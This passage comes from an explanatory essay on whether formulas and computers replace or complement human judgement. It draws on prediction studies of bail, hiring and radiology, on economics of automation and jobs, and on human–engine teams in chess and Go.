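Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to such uses on moral grounds, whatever their accuracy. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgement and draws on a person's values and life experience. He argued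 that computers should not do the work of a judge or a therapist, even if they became able to.

The prediction studies do not test that moral claim. They do show that much of the work professionals had treated as judgement was really calculation. Formulas forecast about as well as psychiatrists do whether a prisoner will reoffend, which is a factual question. But someone still has to choose how high the risk must be before the state may keep him locked up, and no record of past cases contains the right answer.

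A 1974 dispute in Denver shows how people can separate deciding which effects matter from rating the options. The police wanted a new bullet that would be more likely to stop an attacker, while opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue over particular bullets. As Dawes recounts, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which effects they cared about, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the psychologists weighted the effects equally. They used the sum to choose a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and the city adopted it. The calculation was trivial, but it was useful only once the policymakers had said which effects mattered.

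The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a claim that the evidence can test more directly. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986), he argued that only beginners follow rules, while an expert driver or nurse recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and responds without working anything out. When experts are asked for their rules, they give the ones they learned as beginners, so a program that contains those rules should perform below expert level.

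Dreyfus may be right about how experts think, but a formula can match experts' results without copying their thinking. MYCIN's rules matched specialists on ten cases, and Goldberg's weighted sums beat psychologists who believed the diagnosis depended on subtle patterns among the scores. The skill Dreyfus described appeared in these studies mostly as C, which was small in Goldberg's data.

Dreyfus's argument applies better to an earlier stage of the work. Einhorn's formula needed doctors to recognise the features of the tissue under a microscope first, and nobody in the 1970s could write that skill down as rules. Engineers eventually trained neural networks on large numbers of labelled images instead of writing rules for what to look for. Dreyfus acknowledged in a 1992 edition of his book that his original objection did not apply to neural networks, though he doubted that they would generalise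 as people do.

### Bail, hiring and X-rays

Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases on its own, let researchers repeat Meehl's comparison with far more data. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did so for bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In New York City, judges decided whether defendants awaited trial at home or in jail, and state law told them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers had records of about 750,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained a program to predict failure to appear from the charge and the defendant's record and age.

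They then had to deal with unobserved outcomes. If the program would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can know whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may have seen a "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

The researchers relied on some judges being stricter than others and on cases reaching them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks 10 of them to jail. The researchers then compare the number of missed court dates among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers never have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. In the real data, the program chose the extra people to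 jail much better than the strict judges did.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that, across the city, the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but the researchers still found gains under much less favourable assumptions. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, as one would expect from Goldberg's work.

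No judge saw the program's predictions, so these figures describe a computer replacing the judge's forecast rather than advising the judge. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the use of such advice in Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a simpler risk score in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences committed before trial did not fall.

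In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who were free to ignore a test's advice. Fifteen firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, which mattered because many workers left these jobs within months.

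Managers could still hire an applicant the test rated yellow while a higher-rated green one was available. Those who made more of these exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, which suggests that they were not noticing something the test missed. Green applicants whom managers passed over and later hired also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The researchers found no sign in the output data they had that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The test improved hiring overall, but making more exceptions reduced the benefit.

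Radiologists could more plausibly claim to know something that a program did not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists worked with and without an AI program's estimated probability of each disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program did not have. The program alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

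The clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy. The AI predictions did not on average, so the program failed even to amplify the radiologists' skill. Radiologists did better with the program when its predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated them as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist and a program both react to the same shadow, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have seen different things. The researchers calculated that a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to the program or to a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the program. That result could change if radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly or if it were presented in a better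 way. Later studies of diagnosis by language models examined the same problem with much more capable systems.

### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb accept that computers are taking over prediction and argue that this makes people's judgement more valuable. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, and judgement as working out how good or bad each possible result of an action would be. Judgement in the ordinary sense is broader, since it also includes noticing facts that a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. Prediction and judgement in the book's sense are economic complements because a decision needs both, so if prediction becomes cheaper, people should make more decisions and want more judgement.

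An invented case shows how this could work. Half of all tumours of a certain kind are dangerous and the rest are harmless. Operating on a harmless one does 30 points of harm. Operating on a dangerous one is worth 20 points to half the patients, but does 10 points of harm to the other half, who would rather avoid the side effects. A long conversation reveals which group a patient is in. Without a test to tell which tumours are dangerous, surgery does more harm than good on average even for the patients who want it most, since equal chances of +20 and −30 average −5. The surgeon therefore never operates, whatever the conversation reveals.

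Now suppose a computer can identify the dangerous tumours perfectly. A surgeon who operates on all of them gains an average of 2.5 points per patient. One who first talks to the patients and operates only on those who want surgery gains 5. The conversation, which added nothing without the prediction, now adds 2.5 points per patient.

But better prediction can also make judgement less valuable. Suppose it rains on half of all days, people lose 10 points for getting wet, and some lose 1 point for carrying an umbrella while others lose 9. Without a forecast, people who consider how much they mind carrying it lose 2 fewer points a day on average than those who don't. With a perfect forecast, everyone should carry an umbrella only when it will rain, so how much they mind no longer affects the decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found in later theoretical work that prediction and judgement are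 complements only under certain conditions, including that judgement is not too difficult. Data is therefore needed to show whether they are usually complements.

To test the claim, researchers would have to define judgement before looking at the results. If judgement means whatever computers cannot yet do, no evidence could count against the claim. They could then look at occupations where prediction has become much cheaper and see whether employers pay more for people who are good at weighing up outcomes. If pay and demand for those people fell for reasons other than a shrinking market for the service, the claim would be wrong for that occupation. The bail, hiring and radiology studies do not test this because they measured the accuracy of decisions, not the price of judgement. They do weaken the related hope that people who receive good predictions will automatically use them well.

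The claim would also fail if computers could supply the judgement as easily as the prediction. A program can learn from thousands of past decisions how much risk judges accept in return for keeping someone out of jail, and then apply that trade-off more consistently than they do. Goldberg's weighted sums did something similar with 11 questionnaire scores. Such a program depends on people having made the earlier decisions, and it would repeat any they regretted. But a court satisfied with those decisions might need much less human judgement from then on.

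## What computers did to productivity and jobs, 1987–2016

For years, economists looked for an effect of computers on national output and could not find one. The American economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a newspaper review of a book about manufacturing, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 3.4% a year in the United States between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the first rate and about 58 years at the second. Meanwhile, the share of American workers who used a computer rose from a quarter in mid-1987 to about half in the 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books.

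*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the usual explanations. One is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In standard growth accounting, an input adds to output in proportion to its share of total income. If computers earn 1% of income and firms increase their stock of them by 20% in a year, output rises by only 0.2%, however useful each computer is to its owner. Other explanations are that statisticians measure the output of banks and other services badly, that the gains take time, or that computers were less productive than people thought.

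Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. They found that extra computers added about as much to output as they cost over a single year, but that the gain was up to five times as large over five to seven years. They attributed the larger gain to firms reorganising as well as buying computers, for example by retraining staff and letting front-line employees make decisions that managers used to make. This reorganisation takes years and often costs more than the machines. They also found that firms with both computers and decentralised work were more productive than firms with only one of the two. Well-run firms may be better at both, so the data do not prove that reorganisation caused the gains. But the delay is what we would expect from Engelbart's account of tools, methods and training.

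American productivity growth rose to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to less than half that in the following decade, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. They argue that productivity statistics can easily disappoint while firms are still restructuring around a transformative technology. This is plausible but hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any bad decade to delay. Data on individual firms are better evidence of how computers affected productivity.

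### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

Productivity figures do not show whose work gained in value. To find out, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided jobs into tasks. They called a task routine if it follows explicit rules, which a programmer could write down. Their examples fall into four groups:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
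| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace people | Diagnosis, legal writing, managing others: computers complement people |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect |

In the model, the falling price of computing leads firms to use computers for more of the routine work. Wages for that work fall, and some workers move to non-routine work. Firms need both kinds of work, so getting more routine work done makes each hour of non-routine work more valuable. For example, a lawyer who can find the relevant cases in minutes has more use for her skill in arguing from them. This holds only if the two kinds of work are imperfect substitutes, meaning that a firm cannot fully replace the lawyer's argument with more computation.

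The three economists scored occupations by their tasks, using official job descriptions, and combined the scores with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that computerised more also moved further from routine tasks towards non-routine cognitive ones. The same shift appeared among workers with the same education and within individual occupations, so rising university attendance couldn't fully explain it. The size of the effect is less certain. Autor and colleagues calculated in a working paper that changes in tasks explained 30–40% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998, but the published version put the figure at 60%.

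Routine work was common in middle-paid office and factory jobs. According to Deming's (2015) summary of the research, the labour market "hollowed out" from the 1990s as computers replaced middle-skilled workers and complemented highly skilled ones. Low-paid cleaning and care work also grew. Pay is therefore a poor guide to how easily a computer can do a job.

David Autor explained the pattern with *tacit knowledge*, knowledge that people use but cannot state. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he named the problem after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. People can crack an egg or recognise a friend from behind, but they cannot write out the rules they follow, and until recently programmers needed those rules to automate a task. Dreyfus made a similar argument about experts, but Autor used his to explain employment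 and applied it to cleaners as much as to doctors.

Autor described two ways around the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the environment, for example by laying out a warehouse so that robots never encounter anything unexpected. Or they can build programs that learn unstated rules from examples of what people do. He thought in 2014 that the second approach still had a very long way to go, and that commentators exaggerated how many people machines would replace.

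Because of the second approach, diagnosis and truck driving no longer clearly belong on the right-hand side of the table above. Like Fitts's list, the table recorded what machines could do at the time. The mechanism behind it works whichever tasks are in each column, as long as some remain for people.

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) and a talk with the same title, Autor gave a further reason why the remaining tasks become more valuable. Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a job has two such steps. A person who improves one step's success rate from 80% to 90% raises the whole job's success rate by 5 percentage points if the other step works half the time, and by 10 points if a machine makes the other step work every time. But workers do not necessarily receive the extra value as pay. If newcomers can quickly learn the remaining step, competition from them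 will hold wages down.

Estimates of how many jobs could be automated can differ greatly depending on whether forecasters look at tasks or whole occupations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated each occupation as a unit and estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used what individual workers reported doing and put the share at 9%. A bookkeeper who also calms angry clients counts as automatable in the first estimate but may not in the second.

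### When automating a job creates more of it

Suppose a worker spends ten hours making one unit of a product, and a computer takes on six hours of that work at negligible cost. The worker now needs four hours per unit, so output per worker rises to at most 10/4 = 2.5 times its old level. It rises less if the worker has to check the computer's work.

As with the clerks who process insurance claims, the effect on employment depends on how many more units customers buy. Suppose the price falls in step with the labour time, to 40% of what it was, and demand has a constant elasticity *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales then rise by a factor of 2.5^*e*. Each worker makes 2.5 times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of 2.5^*e* / 2.5, or 2.5^(*e* − 1). For an industry that starts with 100 workers and sells 100 units:

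| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 63 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 158 |

If the firms kept the old price and pocketed the savings, sales would not rise at all and 40 workers would be enough.

In practice, the elasticity of demand also changes over time. The economist James Bessen found that during the 19th century machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, while the number of weavers in America grew. Most people had owned very few clothes, so they bought far more cloth as it became cheaper. Once they had plenty, further improvements to looms reduced the number of weavers.

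### Bank tellers

Bessen's other well-known case is the bank teller. In his talk, Autor cites Bessen's figures to show that after cash machines were introduced, the number of tellers in the United States rose from about 250,000 in 1970 to about 500,000 some 45 years later. People often repeat this as proof that automation creates jobs.

The doubling in the number of bank tellers is weaker evidence that cash machines complement tellers than it looks, because most of it happened in the 1970s, when the machines were still rare. In his 2015 paper, Autor gives 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, while the number of cash machines rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. From 1980 to 2010, the number of tellers grew by about 10% and total American employment by about 40%, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by roughly a fifth.

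Still, tellers did not disappear, and the elasticity example helps to explain why. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by about a third. Branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by about 40%. Together, these changes would have reduced the number of tellers by about 7% (2/3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.93). If each branch is a unit of output, this corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8. This figure is rough because regulators had also made it easier to open branches, and tellers' wages were only part of a branch's costs. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

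The number of tellers later fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to 500,000 in 2016 and 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banks closed branches, partly because customers had begun to bank by computer and phone and partly because of mergers. The cash machine had automated one task inside the branch and made branches cheaper to run, but banking by phone removed much of the reason to visit a branch, which left less for a teller's other skills to complement.

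### Thiel's case for complements

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, made a much more sweeping claim than Autor. In *Zero to One* (2014), he wrote that "computers are complements for humans, not substitutes". He thought that people who feared computers and people who welcomed their own replacement both made the mistake of treating computers like cheap foreign workers.

The first half of his argument concerns what people and computers supply. A worker in Mexico can do what a worker in Texas does, so the two compete. He argued that people and computers, by contrast, are good at fundamentally different things. People form plans and make decisions in complicated situations, while computers process huge amounts of data. The gains from trade are greatest when the partners differ most, so people should gain more from working with computers than from trading with one another.

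Thiel also argued that computers give people a highly specialised trading partner that doesn't compete with them for resources. As people in China became richer, they bought more petrol and meat, which raised the prices Americans paid. A computer needs no petrol, meat or beachfront villa, only what Thiel called a nominal amount of electricity. In a 2016 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, he added that a hundred clones of you would be alarming because they would compete with you, whereas a computer is reassuring because it is so unlike you.

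Thiel's main practical example was fraud at PayPal. In mid-2000 the company was losing more than $10 million a month to stolen credit cards. It was processing hundreds or thousands of transactions a minute, too many for people to check. Its engineers wrote software to cancel suspicious payments automatically, but the thieves changed tactics within an hour or two, and the software could not adapt. The engineers then had the software flag the most suspicious transactions for human analysts, who made the final decision. PayPal made its first quarterly profit in early 2002, after a loss of $29.3 million in the same quarter a year before.

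This looks like synergy, since neither the analysts nor the software could do the job alone. But Thiel was describing his own company's success, and the return to profit must have had other causes too. The failed software also followed fixed rules, and a modern system that learns from each day's new frauds would be harder for the analysts to outperform.

Thiel then applied the design to intelligence work. In 2004 he co-founded Palantir, whose software searches phone records, bank accounts and other data, and flags suspicious activity for a trained analyst. The book says that analysts using the software predicted where insurgents in Afghanistan would plant bombs and exposed insider trading, and that the company was on course for $1 billion in sales in 2014. Sales show that customers valued the software, but not how much it improved the analysts' work, and Thiel had a financial interest in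 the software's success. His co-founder Stephen Cohen (2013) explained the division of labour more cautiously in *The Relationship of Man and Machine*. He said that a computer cannot work on a problem until somebody has framed it, and that only people could do this, "at least for now".

Thiel expected the same in other professions. A lawyer has to explain one solution differently to a client, an opponent and a judge, and a teacher has to adapt a lesson to each pupil. He thought computers might do some of these tasks but could not combine them. He blamed the opposite view partly on computer scientists, who, he said, make their reputations by reducing human abilities to narrow tasks and building computers that beat people at them one by one.

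To show the gap between people and computers, Thiel cited a 2012 Google experiment in which a system with 16,000 processors looked at 10 million still images from YouTube videos and learned to identify a cat with 75% accuracy, whereas a four-year-old does so flawlessly. He concluded that computers surpassing people in every important way were "a worry for the 22nd century". CNNMoney's *Peter Thiel* (2015) reported that he told an audience that year that intelligent robots might threaten middle-class jobs in 100 years, or never. In the 2016 interview he called it an open question, though he still thought computers were extremely far from translating languages well.

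### Which of his premises survived

The cat example was already poor evidence in 2014. Google's researchers had trained the system without telling it which images showed cats, and systems trained on labelled photographs were improving much faster. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of object, a trained person given five guesses missed the right label about 5% of the time. By the end of 2015, a Microsoft system had an error rate of 3.6%. It was still far from seeing as a child does, but it was slightly more accurate than a trained person at sorting photographs. If the difference between people and computers were categorical, it should not have shrunk so quickly.

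Machine translation also improved a few months after the 2016 interview, when Google introduced a neural network that cut its translation errors by about 60% on several language pairs. Language models can now rewrite the same argument for a client or a judge. The point about electricity has also weakened, since the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

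Other parts of the argument don't depend on computers' weaknesses. As Simon had pointed out, partners can gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. A firm can still benefit from an analyst who notices a new kind of fraud before the software has any examples of it, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Someone also still has to decide how many honest customers a company may wrongly block to stop one thief.

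Two of Thiel's inferences were doubtful regardless of what computers could do. Tractors replaced horses despite being very different from them, and an employer may likewise replace a worker with a machine that produces the same result more cheaply in a completely different way. Computers don't compete with people for beachfront villas, but their owners may. If income moves from clerks to the owners of software, those owners can outbid the clerks.

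In *Will robots make our lives better or worse?*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (2014) replied that Thiel was relying on history to repeat itself. When machines replaced muscle, people became richer and spent more on personal service and on the products of other people's minds. DeLong wrote that the same might happen when machines take over routine brainwork, but that this was far from certain.

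### Displacement and new tasks

Thiel told the same 2015 audience that the middle class should blame globalisation. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues did estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0–2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. But Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots also reduced employment. They compared American districts whose industries were more or less exposed to industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Robots could replace these workers well before the 22nd century because tasks such as welding a car door don't require general intelligence.

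In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, whether a technology complements or substitutes for workers overall depends on how much it saves. Automation displaces workers by moving some of their tasks to machines, but it also lowers costs, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Workers therefore fare worst when a machine is just good enough to replace them. Suppose a worker does a task for $20 an hour and a machine does the same work for $19. The firm will replace the worker, but a saving of $1 will hardly lower prices or create jobs elsewhere. If the machine costs $2 an hour, the displacement is the same but the saving is 18 times as large.

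Inventing new tasks has the opposite effect, because people usually do them better than machines at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. The effect can be large. Autor and colleagues later found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The tellers who moved from counting cash to selling loans are a small example, though the number of tellers eventually fell.

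Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of displacement and new tasks from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only about 0.35%. Over 30 years the difference adds up to roughly a tenth of labour demand, before counting the gains from higher productivity, which also slowed. These estimates are indirect because nobody recorded each task as it moved from workers to machines. Workers' share of income can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

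If the estimates are roughly right, the decades when computers spread through offices and factories were less favourable to workers than the previous four decades. In the model, new tasks do not necessarily keep pace with automation. The model also assumes that people have the advantage in a new task when it first appears. A computer that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would remove that advantage.

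## Chess and Go before and after the machines won, 1997–2026

Board games let researchers follow one task from the years when people did it better to the years when computers did it far better, because the rules stay the same and players record every move.

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, soon to be world chess champion, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1996 he narrowly beat Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined about 200 million positions a second. He lost the rematch in 1997, thirty years later than Newell and Simon had forecast. Deep Blue was at most slightly better than the best human players. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay that it was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". By then, a $50 program on a home computer could beat most grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title.

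Kasparov thought matches between people and computers were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. Those years were also the most promising for a partnership, because people and computers were about equally good but made different mistakes.

### Advanced chess

In 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov introduced a format he called advanced chess in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer with a database of past games and an *engine*, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the León match ended 3–3.

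Kasparov explained that the engines helped both players avoid tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. A formula had similarly helped Meehl's weaker counsellors catch up. But these were two very short matches, and no engine played alone, so the León results are only weak evidence of amplification and no evidence of synergy.

### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a *freestyle* tournament, in which entrants could consult any engines, books or colleagues they liked. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the results of the 43-entrant main event. An anonymous team called ZackS scored 6.5 points out of 8, a point more than anyone else. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, played alone on 16 processors and scored 3.5. A second Hydra, with 32 processors and some human intervention, scored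 only 4, though its operators had installed an untested version two days earlier.

ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and his strong colleague, who also had computers. The team turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and says some of the grandmasters in the event were 1,000 points stronger. Under the standard rating formula, a player 1,000 points behind should score 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)) points per game, or about one point in every 317 games.

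The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Shredder and Fritz. For each move, they usually picked three or fewer candidates, based on their own experience or the engines' agreement. They divided the candidates between them and analysed each at length with the engines. When either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' assessments.

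They thought their main strengths were preparing openings and knowing how each engine judged different kinds of position. Stephen had already run more than 10,000 engine games on the site. They also knew how to get around the *horizon effect*, in which an engine searches a certain number of moves ahead and misses something decisive just beyond. A person can play a promising line forward on the board and have the engine search again from there.

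The decisive game of the final shows both strengths. Stephen had found an aggressive pawn move in an old correspondence game, and the team reached that position from preparation while their opponent was using up time. On move 23, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, because they thought this would interfere with Black's only sensible plan. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black slightly ahead, but the amateurs won. The game shows what they were trying to add to the engines' analysis, though the win does not prove that the queen move was best. They also admitted that in very complicated positions they often could not work out what to do in the time available.

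Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

Calling Cramton and Stephen "weak" is misleading, because they were weak at chess without a computer but highly experienced at playing with one, which was what the tournament tested. Kasparov's lesson is plausible, but one tournament is thin evidence for it. He was explaining one team's success after it had won, and nobody had asked similar players to try different processes. ZackS reached a later final, in March 2007, but came 54th of 112 in the next main event that June.

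### Engines catch up

By June 2007, about half the entrants had stopped intervening and let their engines play automatically, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). An entry called Mission Control, an engine running alone on 32 processors, won the main event without losing a game. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, and none of the grandmasters qualified.

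Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Mission Control came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, also a strong player. Mission Control was running Rybka, an engine Rajlich had written, so he presumably knew its weaknesses better than anyone. He had also won the third tournament. Nickel (2014) reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* that Anson Williams, an English player who had won such events since 2007, led the winning team in a 30-player event in 2014. Repeated wins are harder to explain by luck than a single win, so they suggest that some people were still contributing something.

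People also introduced mistakes. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* reviews games from one freestyle event that a player won without earning a clearly decisive advantage. In several, someone entered the wrong move. In another, a player short of time thought he had blundered and resigned a position that was only slightly worse. These players lost points that an engine playing alone would have kept.

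### Regan's comparison

Tournament results depend on a few games, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, compared the quality of the moves. His study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers 4,374 performances, 850 of them from the main freestyle series of 2005–2008. A performance is usually one entrant's games in one event, with at least 100 moves to analyse. Regan checked every performance with Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine stronger than those the teams had used.

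Regan used two basic measures. *Move-matching* is the percentage of a player's moves that were also Stockfish's first choice. *Average error* is how much worse, on average, Stockfish rated the player's moves than its own choices, in units of roughly one pawn. He calculated the error both in raw form and with an adjustment for positions where one side was already ahead, since players tend to give away more in those positions.

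He then ranked the 850 freestyle performances alongside 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. Freestyle performances took 85 when ranked by move-matching, but slightly fewer than 50 when ranked by average error, whether raw or adjusted.

Move-matching and average error can rank players differently. In an invented example, one player matches Stockfish on seven moves out of ten and loses 0.4 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.12 pawns per move. Another matches on only five moves but loses just 0.1 pawns on each of the rest, for an average error of 0.05.

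Move-matching shows how often a team found the same move as a stronger engine, but it counts a harmless alternative and a blunder equally. Average error separates the two, so it is closer to what decides games, though neither measure shows who would have won a match. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players. If a team looked further ahead than Stockfish and found a better move, both measures would count it against the team.

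The comparison has other problems. The engine performances with the lowest average error came from long test matches in which the engines had more time than freestyle teams did, which may have made the teams look worse than they were. But some of the 850 "freestyle" performances were by engines playing unattended rather than by human-computer teams.

Regan wrote in a separate position paper, *Human-Computer Complementarity*, that people coordinating engines outperformed engines playing alone, and that his research had verified this. His move-matching results support the claim, but his error results do not. The results suggest that human-computer teams in 2005–2008 played differently from engines and were at least competitive with them, but the study does not establish that the teams played better.

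### What a draw can show

Freestyle players had about an hour for a whole game. Correspondence players have days for each move, which should give them the best chance to add to what an engine finds. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines because it could hardly stop players from using them at home.

The federation's 34th world championship final began in December 2024. In August 2026, Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". The federation hopes to have 17 players in the next final. If the current final is the same size, it has 136 games, of which about 73 had been drawn.

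Strong correspondence players say they do much more than copy the engine. Wolff Morrow, then ninth in the federation's American rankings, described his method in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). He lists candidate moves by type, makes the engine examine ideas that neither had yet considered, and studies each opponent's earlier games for weak openings. He does not always play the move the engine rates highest. He was still using a computer from 2008, which suggests that his results did not depend only on hardware.

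But Morrow also said that draws were becoming more common, and that within 25 years a careful player with a good database and engine would in effect play perfectly. He may have been too confident in people. He doubted that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, would reach even the semi-finals of the leading engine tournament. Leela Chess Zero, which copied AlphaZero's approach, won that tournament in 2019.

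Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world final, gave a more specific example of a human contribution. He told New in Chess that he had spent 38 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a pawn one square, a plan he thought no computer would find. The game still ended in a draw.

There are at least two possible explanations for so many draws. People may no longer add anything, so that every game is one strong engine against another. Or chess may be a draw when both sides play soundly, and engines may now be good enough to avoid losing even to an opponent who understands the position better. In that case, Edwards's plan could have improved on the engine's play and still not have been enough to win.

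More world finals will not settle the question, because every player in them is a person with an engine. Someone would have to organise a match between human-computer pairs and the same engines playing alone, with these conditions:

- Both sides use the same engine and hardware, and have the same computing time.
- Games start from unbalanced positions in which one side is close to winning, so that small differences in skill can change the result.
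- The opponents play each starting position twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits from the imbalance.
- The organisers fix the number of games in advance and record typing errors separately.

Suppose 100 ordinary games produce only two wins, both for the pairs. If the two sides were equally good, the pairs would take both wins a quarter of the time, so the result would mean very little. Now suppose the two sides play 100 unbalanced positions twice each, and 40 of those positions end with one side ahead. If the sides were equally good, the pairs would come out ahead on 30 or more of the 40 only about once in a thousand tries.

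Assigned positions would remove the openings, where Morrow and the 2005 winners thought they contributed most. The organisers would therefore also need a set of games in which players chose their own openings, although many more of those would be drawn. If the pairs gained nothing in either set, we could reasonably conclude that people no longer improve on a chess engine's moves.

### Learning from a stronger player

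People can also use an engine for training and then play without it. Kasparov pointed out that a child anywhere in the world with a computer could practise against a top-level opponent. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, but players then broke the record twenty times by 2010. Computers were probably one reason, but coaching and the number of tournaments changed too.

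Go provides better data. In this East Asian board game, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Go was harder for computers than chess, and they overtook people suddenly. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five games of an earlier private match against AlphaGo. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* recounts that he came to see the game completely differently and rose rapidly in the rankings.

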